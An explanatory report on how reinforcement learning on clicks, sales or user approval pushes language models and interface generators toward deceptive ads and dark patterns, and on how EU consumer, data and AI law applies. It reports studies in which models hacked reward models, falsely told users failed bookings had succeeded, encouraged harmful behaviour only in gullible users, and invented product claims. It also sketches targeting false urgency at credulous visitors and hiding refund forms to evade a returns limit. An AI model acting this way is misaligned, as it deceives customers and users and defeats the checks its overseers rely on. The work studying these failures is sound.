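*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used reinforcement learning to train a tool that suggests new versions of advertisers' text. Meta first trained a reward model, a separate model that scores how well an ad is likely to perform, on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads. The ads in each pair differed only in their main text, so Meta could attribute the difference in clicks to the wording. The reward model learned to give a higher score to the ad with more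 clicks per view. On new pairs, it identified the better-performing ad about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

They then trained the ad-writing model to maximise the average value of this formula:

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀) − α × length(y)

Here x is the text the model starts from and y is the ad it writes. The first term, r, is the reward model's score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model π has drifted from the original model π₀, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The last term discourages long ads, because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

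The drift penalty preserves the original model's habits, including any deceptive ones, rather than protecting consumers. Leaving length aside, the formula's known solution multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the original model puts a false deadline in 10% of its ads, and the reward model scores those ads 2β higher than the rest. Training raises the odds of a false deadline by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the share of ads with one grows from 10% to 45%. With the same scores, a larger β would keep the share closer to 10%, but no value of β would bring it below that.

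Meta tested the trained model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. Some received suggestions from AdLlama and others from a model trained to imitate selected ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8.

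The test did not measure whether the ads were accurate. The other goals Jiang and colleagues list for future versions include creativity and following the advertiser's instructions, but not truthfulness. But advertisers had to select each suggestion before Facebook would show it, so a person could reject a false one.

The reward was also based on clicks, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a stand-in for purchases because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. This can make the problem worse, because a misleading ad gets credit for a click even if the person then discovers the real price and leaves without buying anything.

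During training, the scores kept rising after the text began to get repetitive or irrelevant. The model was exploiting flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers dealt with this by using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model. People easily notice repetitive text, but a false claim that reads well is harder to catch this way unless the raters can check it against the facts.

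### What models learn from simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured deception. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, each compared two pitches for the same product and chose one. One version of the training taught the model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the reasons customers gave. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

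GPT-4o then compared pitches for 1,024 new products with the original descriptions and flagged misrepresentations. El and Zou ran the experiment with two sets of simulated customers, one based on short biographies and one on details such as age and income. The table shows the share of pitches flagged:

| Model and customers | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
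|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Llama, demographic details | 2.44% | 2.70% | 3.58% |
| Qwen, biographies | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, demographic details | 1.17% | 1.27% | 1.24% |

In one case, the original Llama or Qwen model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the model was trained on choices and reasons, its pitch advertised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which wasn't in the product description.

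Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, but usually only slightly. Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more pitches out of 1,024, and its largest increase is about twelve. Several of the differences are no bigger than the variation between repeated runs of the GPT-4o check. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches, but 20 is a small sample for judging something that happens once or twice in a hundred.

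The link between deception and sales is weaker still. With the biography-based customers, Llama's trained pitches beat its original ones about 56% of the time, and real people also preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. But Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its pitches won almost exactly half the time, so the extra false claims hardly helped it sell. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

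Unlike the simulated customers, real customers can look things up and punish a seller for invented details, an important limitation that El and Zou acknowledge. Many shoppers, however, do not check what a watch case is made of before they buy the watch.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found much larger changes when they rewarded models for user approval instead of sales (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one scenario, a simulated user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system returns an error. The user cannot see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. Over training, Llama 3 8B learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In some conversations it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

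The chatbot could deceive users because it had information they lacked and they rated it before they could discover the truth. A shopper who reads "only 2 left" is in much the same position. The shop knows how many pairs it has, and the purchase counts as a success before the shopper can find out.

A second scenario matters more for runtime-generated interfaces. Simulated users talked to a chatbot about personal problems such as drug use, and a few gullible or overly dependent users rated it well when it encouraged their harmful behaviour. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

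If software could identify misled buyers equally well, it could also avoid losing the 21 wanted sales that the shoe shop lost by showing the clock. It would show the clock only to people likely to believe it and the honest page to everyone else. In the ideal case, 10,000 visitors would produce 291 wanted sales and 120 mistaken ones, a total of 411. Visitors who would have disliked the clock would never see it, so they would have nothing to complain about.

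Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate every user in their experiment, and simulated gullible users may be easier to recognise than real ones. The team did find the same kinds of behaviour in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

### From text to whole pages

These experiments trained models to write ads, sales pitches and chat replies. Nobody appears to have published a test that trained an interface generator on conversion data and counted its dark patterns before and after training. Extending the results from text to interfaces is therefore an inference.

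*Adaptive User Interface Generation Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system that adapts interfaces to users and judges it by clicks, how long users stay and how often they return. It treats a higher click rate as a sign that the interface is more attractive and meets users' needs, an assumption that dark patterns break. It reports no measure of deception. WebGen-R1, cited as related work in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to build whole websites, but its stated aim is to make them functional and attractive.

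It is still fairly safe to infer that optimising for conversion favours deceptive designs on platforms that test finished pages. These tests compare conversion rates in the same way whether versions differ in wording or layout, and Luguri and Strahilevitz showed that changing the steps needed to decline an offer can more than double acceptance. Testing will favour such designs as long as some of the versions contain them, as generated shop components often do.

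The case that optimisation favours deception is weaker for generators trained on sales. A page involves many more choices than a two-sentence ad, so it is harder to tell which one led to a purchase. Purchases are also rare. If Meta found them too noisy to train on, a single shoe shop could not train on them either, and only a supplier that pools results from many shops is likely to have enough data. Such a supplier could then spread one shop's successful dark pattern to all the others.

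### Refunds, repeat customers and lost trust

Defenders of conversion testing can fairly point out that sensible businesses want customers to come back. A longer test could count repeat purchases as well as first ones. If each satisfied buyer makes *k* further purchases and misled buyers never return, the honest page produces 300 + 291*k* sales and the deceptive page 390 + 270*k*. The honest page sells more once *k* exceeds about 4.3. If 30% of misled buyers also claim refunds, that threshold falls to 2.7.

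A grocer's customers might return that often within a month or two, but a shoe shop's customers could take years. Few tests last that long. The *PageLLM* test ran for little more than a week and Meta's for ten weeks. In a fast loop, the software would have replaced the page many times before customers made their repeat purchases.

With subscriptions, a longer test can even favour deception. A customer who doesn't realise that a free trial has become a paid membership keeps paying until they notice. Those payments add to the deceptive page's revenue, so its advantage may be larger when a trader compares pages by revenue over a year instead of by sign-ups.

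Customers lose trust in a business only if they realise it has deceived them. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, aggressive dark patterns produced the most enrolments, but mild ones were less likely to anger people, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A business that weighs complaints against sales would therefore have reason to prefer mild dark patterns, which still more than doubled enrolment.

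An A/B test can also miss lost trust because the damage spreads to both versions of the page. If a misled customer leaves an angry review, it puts off future visitors to the honest version as well as the deceptive one. Sales fall for both, and the difference between them, which is all the test measures, may barely change. Shops can detect this damage by comparing whole regions or time periods, but that takes far more customers than comparing two pages.

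In the long run, a well-known brand with regular customers and easy returns may well lose money on deceptive pages, and it has the data to find out, but a seller that most customers use only once has much less to lose.

### Limits on what the software may try

A trader can also restrict which versions the software may produce or show. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a company's trial of its own chat agent, Javo, which was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training favoured replies that had come before progress towards a sale, which is roughly the kind of reward that could encourage deception. Another part used 34,000 examples to teach the agent not to offer discounts or make claims that the shop's own data didn't support. Its instructions and filters also ruled out false urgency, false scarcity and invented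 reviews.

Over five months, the trial randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to Javo or to no agent. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo. Auditors found banned pressure tactics in 0.01% of its replies. Customers returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% without an agent. In a separate test with simulated customers, a version of Javo trained without the 34,000 examples scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling, compared with 7.01 for the full version. That difference is within the margin of error, so the restrictions reduced sales little, if at all.

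Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent statistical review or public registration. Many of the sites came from Tannenbaum's own network of clients and agencies. Javo talks to customers inside a fixed chat window and doesn't redesign the rest of the shop. Even so, the results show that a company can train an agent to sell while measuring and limiting how it does so.

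The shoe shop's deceptive page would have broken one of the trial's rules, which allowed the return rate to rise by no more than half a percentage point. If 30% of misled buyers return their shoes, and ordinary returns are the same on both pages, mistaken sales add 0.9 percentage points to the honest page's return rate and 9.2 to the deceptive page's. That difference of 8.3 points is far over the limit, even though the deceptive page still sells more after refunds. The page would pass only if fewer than about 2% of misled buyers asked for their money back, which is possible with a small monthly fee that few people notice.

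A limit on returns also works only if the software can't change the returns process. If it can, it may lower the return rate by hiding the refund form, losing fewer sales than if it removed the clock. Software that controls the whole site can likewise reduce the measured harm by making it harder to complain or cancel.

Fact-checking is another kind of limit. *LandingAgent* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for landing pages, which are designed to get visitors to sign up or buy. The paper notes that models given a plain request often invent features, customer testimonials and performance figures. In this system, a separate model compares the page's claims with a summary of what the trader supplied and sends the page back for changes if too many claims lack support. The process stops after three rounds, even if the page still fails the check.

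Such a check could remove an invented review, unless the trader supplied it, but it would do little about dark patterns that make no factual claim, such as a pre-ticked box.

Developers could instead build the penalty into training. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to try to reduce deception in conversation. For pages, a developer could subtract points for each dark pattern found by a detector like the one in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, which also looks for other design faults. The developer would not have to wait for refunds, but the generator would learn to avoid only what the detector can recognise.

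Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which the screening model was less likely to catch. Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in several other cases. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total.

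Companies that offer model training as a service could impose limits of their own, as OpenAI already does for politics. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected it. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

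## European rules in force, and whether they require intent

Four European Union laws limit what sales software may show customers, however a company chooses to train it: the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

Suppose the shoe shop sells to customers in the EU from its own website and uses an interface generator to build its checkout. The page shows "Only 2 left", although the shop has 40 pairs in the storeroom. Below that, a panel offers membership of a shoe club. Its large orange "Continue" button completes the order, starts a membership at €5 a month and lets the shop pass the customer's email address to advertisers. The panel includes all this accurately in small print. The only option to decline is a line of pale grey text at the bottom of the page. The owner asked for a checkout that would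 sell more, glanced at the result and published it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Conduct it covers | Does intent matter? | Effect required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except most small ones | Designing, organising or operating an interface | No | Deception, manipulation or materially distorted choice |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | All traders | Anything directly connected with selling to consumers | Not for misleading practices, but some other provisions mention purpose or knowledge | Usually a likely change in the average consumer's decision |
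| GDPR, consent | Businesses that decide why and how to use personal data | Asking for consent and relying on it | Not for validity, but a fine requires intent or negligence | None |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Disputed | A changed decision, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |

### What Article 25 of the Digital Services Act leaves out

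Article 25 of the DSA is the EU rule most closely associated with dark patterns, a term the DSA's preamble uses. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, providers of online platforms "shall not design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An authority need not prove intent, since the preamble includes designs that have the effect of distorting choice, even if that was not their purpose.

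Article 25 of the *Digital Services Act* applies only to online platforms, which are services that store what their users supply and show it to the public at those users' request, such as social networks and marketplaces. It does not bind a shop that sells its own shoes from its own site. If the shop listed the shoes on a marketplace, Article 25 would bind the marketplace's operator, unless the operator was a micro or small enterprise, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

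Article 25(2) removes much of the prohibition's remaining scope by excluding practices "covered by" the Directive or the GDPR. On a broad reading, the Directive covers any practice it could apply to, even one that turns out to be lawful, which would leave Article 25 almost no role in online shopping. On a narrow reading, the Directive covers only what it forbids, so Article 25 could still catch a design that the Directive allows. In a 2025 report on how the DSA fits with other laws, the European Commission acknowledged that the boundary was unclear and that this made enforcement harder.

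Article 25 clearly covers manipulation that involves neither consumer sales nor personal data. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the example of platforms for business customers. A marketplace that made it hard for the shoe shop's owner to close a seller account could breach Article 25, because the Directive protects only consumers and the owner uses the marketplace as a business. The Commission may also issue guidelines on particular practices, such as making a service harder to leave than to join, but Osborne Clarke reported in July 2025 that the Commission had not yet done so.

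On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in the first decision to find a breach of the DSA. The three breaches were the design of the blue tick that marks "verified" accounts, a poor public archive of advertisements, and a failure to give researchers access to public data. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), anyone could pay for the tick without X meaningfully checking who they were. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to the tick's effect on users, which was to deceive them and expose them to impersonation and other scams.

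The Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the DSA does not oblige platforms to verify their users. X broke the rules by suggesting that it had verified its users. Similarly, a shop need not tell customers how many items it has in stock, but if it does, the number should be true.

The European Commission's case against X took almost two years, although anyone could see the design at issue by opening the site. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). In October 2025 it also reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their tools for reporting illegal content. Neither case involved an ordinary shop's checkout.

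### The directive that covers most web selling

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers almost everything the shoe shop does online. In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), but the Directive stays in force until the EU's lawmakers adopt a successor.

The Directive binds traders of any size and anyone acting in their name or on their behalf. It covers any act, omission or statement by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The definition does not mention interfaces or design, but it includes the stock warning because the shop displays it to sell shoes.

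An authority can show that a practice is unfair in four ways:

- The practice appears on a blacklist in Annex I. These practices are unfair in all circumstances, so the authority need not show any effect on consumers.
- The practice is misleading (Articles 6 and 7). It gives false information, deceives through its overall presentation, or omits or hides information that consumers need.
- The practice is aggressive (Articles 8 and 9). It uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice.
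- The practice breaches the general clause (Article 5). It falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of an honest trader, and it causes or is likely to cause material distortion of consumers' behaviour.

A practice causes material distortion when it appreciably impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so leads to a different choice. To count as misleading or aggressive, a practice must also be likely to change a consumer's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, confirmed in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) that false information alone does not make a practice misleading. But the court counted any decision directly related to whether to buy a product, including the decision to enter a shop. By the same logic, a false notice that only gets a visitor to open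 the checkout could meet this requirement.

### Careful traders and honest mistakes

In a case about skiing holidays, the CJEU held that professional diligence, the standard of care in the general clause, does not apply to misleading practices. A shop owner whose interface misleads consumers therefore cannot use as a defence that they chose a reputable tool and checked its work.

Two travel agencies in Innsbruck competed to sell these holidays to British school groups. One of them, Team4 Travel, described some hotels in its brochure as "exclusive", meaning that no other agency could offer them on the dates shown. Its director had first checked that no other agency had booked rooms there. Its contracts with the hotels barred them from giving the rooms to anyone else without Team4's written consent, and set penalties for breach. The hotels still let the rival agency, CHS, reserve rooms for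 the same dates, but Team4 didn't know this when it sent out the brochure.

CHS sued to stop the claim of exclusivity and lost twice, the second time because Team4 had met the standard of professional diligence. Austria's supreme court then referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled against Team4's defence in *CHS Tour Services GmbH contre Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013). *Diligence cannot undo unfairness* (2013), a blog post on the judgment, explains that Article 6 has its own test for misleading practices, which does not mention diligence. If the authority also had to prove a lack of diligence, the specific rules on misleading practices would add nothing to the general clause.

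An owner who tells a generator to avoid deception and reads every page before publishing is in much the same position as Team4. If the owner misses a false stock figure that is likely to influence customers, the page is still misleading.

In the CJEU case *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a Hungarian cable television customer, Mr Szabó, asked UPC for the last day he had already paid for so that he could cancel then. UPC mistakenly gave him a date a month too late. He cancelled from that date and had to pay an extra 5,243 forints for a period when he was also paying a new provider. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court set the fine aside, describing the error as a single unintended wrong digit that affected one customer.

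The CJEU disagreed on nearly every point. It called the alleged lack of intent "entirely irrelevant", noting that the Directive lets authorities act without evidence of intention or negligence. It was enough that the information was wrong and could lead a customer to a worse decision, even though UPC had misinformed only one person, the cost was small and Mr Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

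A model that writes a false "Only 2 left" because shops often say so is no more deliberate than a clerk who types the wrong digit, and the ruling treats both errors the same way. It also answers one objection to applying the Directive to runtime-generated interfaces, because a false statement can be a misleading practice even if only one customer ever sees it. Proving it may be difficult, though.

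Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, traders can breach the Directive with a dark pattern they did not intend. The guidance applies the Directive to unfair practices "regardless of their classification", and although it is not binding, it agrees with *UPC*. Osborne Clarke, which quotes the guidance, argues that a dark pattern requires "a certain level of intent", because nobody manipulates, steers or tricks a customer without making a conscious decision. This is close to Brignull's original use of the term and may be right about what the words mean, but a court applying the Directive doesn't have to decide whether a design is a dark pattern. Germany's digital industry association, BVDW (2025), considers a design's practical implementation decisive, and not only its claimed purpose.

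### Where purpose and knowledge still matter

*UPC* concerned Article 6, and other parts of the Directive are less clear about intent. deceptive.design's *Legislation in the European Union* paraphrases several entries on the blacklist. One forbids advertising a price when the trader "knows" the product will not be available at that price. Another forbids falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, "to rush the user".

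The shoe shop's restarting clock fits the second description, except perhaps for the required purpose. The owner could argue that the software had no purpose and that nobody at the shop wanted to rush anyone. A court could still infer the purpose from the design, since a clock that counts down to nothing has no function except to rush customers. The authority can avoid this argument by relying on Article 6, because the clock gives false information about a special price, but it must then show that the clock was likely to affect customers' decisions.

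The general clause requires a lack of professional diligence, so an owner can cite careful checks in its defence. An owner who only glanced at a generated checkout before publishing it has little evidence of diligence. According to the Commission's guidance, diligence includes taking appropriate measures to ensure that an interface doesn't distort consumers' decisions. Neither the guidance nor the Directive specifies how many versions an owner must read when software generates dozens a day.

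Knowledge can also matter when software treats some customers differently. The Directive normally measures a practice against the average consumer, but if a trader directs the practice at a particular group, the standard becomes the average member of that group. For people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, what the trader could reasonably have foreseen also matters.

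This could matter for software that learns to show a false deadline only to the visitors most likely to believe it. The shop's owner might argue that the shop never targeted credulous people and could not have foreseen that the software would. That argument is weaker if the owner bought the software because it adapts pages to each visitor.

### Is the stock warning misleading?

The stock warning is the easier part of the checkout page to judge. It is false, because the page shows 2 pairs in stock when the shop has 40, and it concerns availability, which Article 6 lists. In the *CHS* case, the CJEU treated the claim that only Team4 could offer certain hotels as a claim about availability.

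Article 6 is more useful than the blacklist against false claims of limited stock, because it covers them without requiring intent. The blacklist's entry on false urgency covers only claims of limited time. A separate entry covers inaccurate information about the chance of finding a product elsewhere, but it requires an intention to make the customer buy on worse terms than the market normally offers.

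The authority still has to show that the warning was likely to change the average consumer's decision. The shop might use its own test results to argue that the average consumer was unaffected. In the invented test of the honest and deceptive pages, the deceptive one gained only 90 extra sales from 10,000 visitors, so about 99% of visitors would have made the same choice on either page.

This argument probably fails. Most of those visitors were never going to buy shoes that day, so their indifference is weak evidence of how people with a pair in the basket would react. The Directive's preamble also states that the average-consumer test is not statistical. Judges decide how a typical consumer would react, and someone who believes that only two pairs are left has an obvious reason to order at once instead of comparing prices.

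### Is the hidden decline button unfair?

The shoe club panel is harder to judge because every statement in it is true. The closest CJEU ruling is *Compass Banca*, from November 2024. The bank, based in Italy, offered personal loans together with insurance, some of it for risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority concluded that many customers thought they had to buy it. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) reports that the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. The bank had refused to leave seven days between signing the loan and signing the insurance.

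The Italian court asked whether the law should still treat the average consumer as a rational calculator, given what psychologists know about biases in decision-making. The CJEU kept its usual description, a consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", but accepted that biases can affect such a person. To find a practice unfair, an authority must "duly" establish that it would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation, and a risk of bias isn't enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold.

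The CJEU also made it harder to call a confusing layout aggressive. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post on the ruling, explains that presenting the loan and the insurance together was not on the blacklist and did not in itself put pressure on customers. It could still be misleading if it made them think they could not get the loan without the insurance. The CJEU left that decision to the Italian court and listed relevant circumstances: borrowers usually need the money, the contracts were complex, the two offers came together and customers had little time.

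An authority could make a similar case against the shoe club panel. A customer who sees one large button marked "Continue" may conclude that accepting membership is part of buying the shoes. Article 7 supports this argument because it treats information as missing if the trader hides it or presents it unclearly. But buying shoes is much less urgent than borrowing money, and a judge may expect a reasonably observant customer to read the small print and scroll down.

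In the *SusBench* test, people usually avoided misleading visual emphasis, which supports the shop's case, but Luguri and Strahilevitz found that even mild dark patterns raise enrolment, which supports the authority's. Neither study tested this panel. An A/B test that moved the decline link next to the orange button would be better evidence, and the shop may already have one.

Other scholars would apply the rules on aggressive practices more widely. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that habit-forming designs exercise undue influence over users. That argument fits a one-page checkout panel poorly, but it would better fit a pop-up that returned until the customer gave in, because repetition is a kind of pressure.

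The Directive is therefore easier to apply to false claims than to manipulative layouts. This is a particular problem for generated pages, because most of the dark patterns in Chen and colleagues' audit were interface interference.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive has narrower rules that cover part of this gap. Osborne Clarke lists a requirement for express consent to extra charges, without preselected options, and a rule on the wording of purchase buttons. An order button must make clear that clicking it creates an obligation to pay, and "Continue" does not. If the shop breaks that rule, the customer is not bound by the membership or, strictly, by the order for the shoes. Nobody has to prove intent or establish how the average consumer would have reacted. Since 19 June 2026, the directive has also required an electronic function for withdrawing from online contracts, according to Morrison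 Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). This should make it harder to trap customers after a purchase.

If a court finds the panel unfair, the authority can order the shop to change it. *Compass Banca* even allows a compulsory cooling-off period if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. For the shoe shop, moving the decline button would probably be enough.

### Consent under the GDPR

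The "Continue" button also lets the shop pass the customer's email address to advertisers. If the shop relies on consent for this, the GDPR applies, whatever the shop's size. The GDPR binds the controller (whoever decides why and how to use the personal data), which here is the shop.

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The customer must give it through a statement or a clear action. A request for consent that appears alongside other matters must be clearly distinguishable from them. In its 2019 *Planet49* ruling, the CJEU held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count as consent.

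The checkout page doesn't meet these conditions. One click pays for the shoes, starts the membership and releases the email address, so it doesn't show that the customer specifically agreed to release the address. The shop must be able to demonstrate consent, and a record of clicks on "Continue" is very weak evidence of it.

An authority has less to prove under the GDPR than under the Directive. It doesn't have to show that a typical customer would have refused if the choice had been clear. The shop breaches the GDPR if it shares the address without valid consent or another legal ground, and the owner's good intentions cannot make the consent valid.

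In January 2022 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let users accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. The CNIL acted under French rules on cookies, which use the GDPR's standard of consent. Judging the sites required little more than counting clicks, which is much easier than estimating how many people a grey button misled.

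Fault does matter for GDPR fines. In its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* ruling, the CJEU held that an authority can impose one only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A company can be negligent without knowing that it is breaking the law, if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was wrongful. The shoe shop's owner saw the checkout before publishing it, so they would struggle to plead ignorance. An owner whose software had changed the consent wording overnight would have a better argument, at least for the first day after the change.

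The GDPR does not cover the stock warning, and it covers the panel only where personal data are involved. If the button started the €5 membership without sharing personal data with advertisers, the shop might not need consent under the GDPR, because it could process the customer's details to run the membership.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

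The two quoted phrases are difficult to reconcile, because "the objective, or the effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary, while "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate. One solution is to read "purposefully" as describing the technique. A false deadline works by pressing people to act quickly, even if the company using it never thought about that. On a stricter reading, a person must have chosen to manipulate, so the ban would not cover a dark pattern that a model merely copied from its training data.

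The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, favour the wider reading. They recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending this, because its training data contain many examples or because manipulation earned it better feedback during training. Interface generators can acquire dark patterns in the same ways. Under the AI Act's preamble, the provider also need not have intended the harm. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the CJEU may eventually read "purposefully" more strictly.

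The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle, because a pair of shoes bought in a hurry or a few months of an unwanted €5-a-month membership is hardly significant harm to one customer. The guidelines do cover financial harm, which is judged by its severity, scale and duration and by how vulnerable the victims are. The Act also refers to harm to a group, which might matter if a supplier's tool put the same panel on many sites. If 1,000 shops each signed up 50 people by mistake, at €60 a year, those customers would lose €3 million a year in total. It is uncertain whether many small losses can add up to significant harm.

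The Act is also difficult to apply to pages that software writes in advance, because it requires an AI system to deploy the technique. The shoe shop's checkout may be an ordinary file that the generator produced last month, and the supplier could argue that its system wrote some code, which the shop then displayed. That argument is much weaker for an interface generated at runtime, where the AI system itself determines what each customer sees.

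The AI Act is therefore unlikely to apply to the shoe shop's checkout. It could apply if software used similar methods to sell expensive loans to people in debt. The company could then be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### "I did not design the page"

The wording of these laws suggests that they can apply to a trader even when a language model designed the deceptive page. The Directive covers a trader's acts, omissions and statements, and a shop that displays "Only 2 left" to its customers has made a statement, whoever wrote it. Article 25 of the DSA applies to platforms that operate a deceptive interface as well as to those that design one. The GDPR holds the controller responsible for having valid consent, and the AI Act covers the use of a system as well as its supply.

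The *CHS* case also resembles the owner's situation. Team4 wrote its own brochure, but the hotels made the claim in it false by acting against Team4's instructions and without its knowledge. The law firm Soulier Avocats concludes in its note on the case, *Unfair commercial practices*, that the advertiser alone is liable, even when it has acted in good faith. A contract may let the trader recover its losses from its partner, but it does not excuse the trader. Similarly, a shop owner might have a claim against the supplier of a faulty generator and still be in breach. Whether the supplier is also liable to the authorities or to consumers is a separate question.

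The objection is stronger when software rewrites a page after the owner has approved it, because the owner made no decision about the new version and may never have seen it. But somebody at the shop chose to let the software change the page and left it running, and the Directive's definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct". Nobody at UPC decided to give Mr Szabó the wrong date either. A page that an intruder altered would be different, because the intruder would not be acting for the shop.

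The owner's lack of intent may still reduce the penalty. In *UPC*, the CJEU let national authorities consider whether a practice was intentional, how often it occurred and how much harm it did. Fault can also decide whether customers get compensation. German law, for example, gives consumers damages for an unfair practice only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently. An owner who published the checkout without reading it was probably negligent.

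## What the proposed Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and explicitly ban deceptive interfaces. It cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. By mid-November neither had taken a position.

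The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the substance of the Directive's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist. Judgments such as *UPC*, which held that intent is irrelevant to a misleading statement, should therefore remain good guides to those rules. The Act would also add nearly twenty obligations in a new Chapter III, on subjects including dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and subscriptions.

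A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, whereas a regulation applies directly, so a regulation would replace 27 national versions with one text. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the more important reason for the switch. The Commission wants to pursue some cases itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) object to the Act's name because the regulation would also govern selling in physical shops. They would call it the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation.

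### A ban that covers every shop

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Most of this wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which binds only online platforms, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, including a shoe shop that sells from its own site. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that a trader's size would matter only when an authority sets the penalty, and that traders outside the EU would also have to comply if they target consumers in the EU.

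Article 10 of the proposed act would cover interfaces that are "likely to" deceive users, wording that Article 25 of the Digital Services Act lacks. An authority could therefore act against a version of a page that a testing platform had shown to only a few hundred visitors, without finding anyone who made a purchase because of it.

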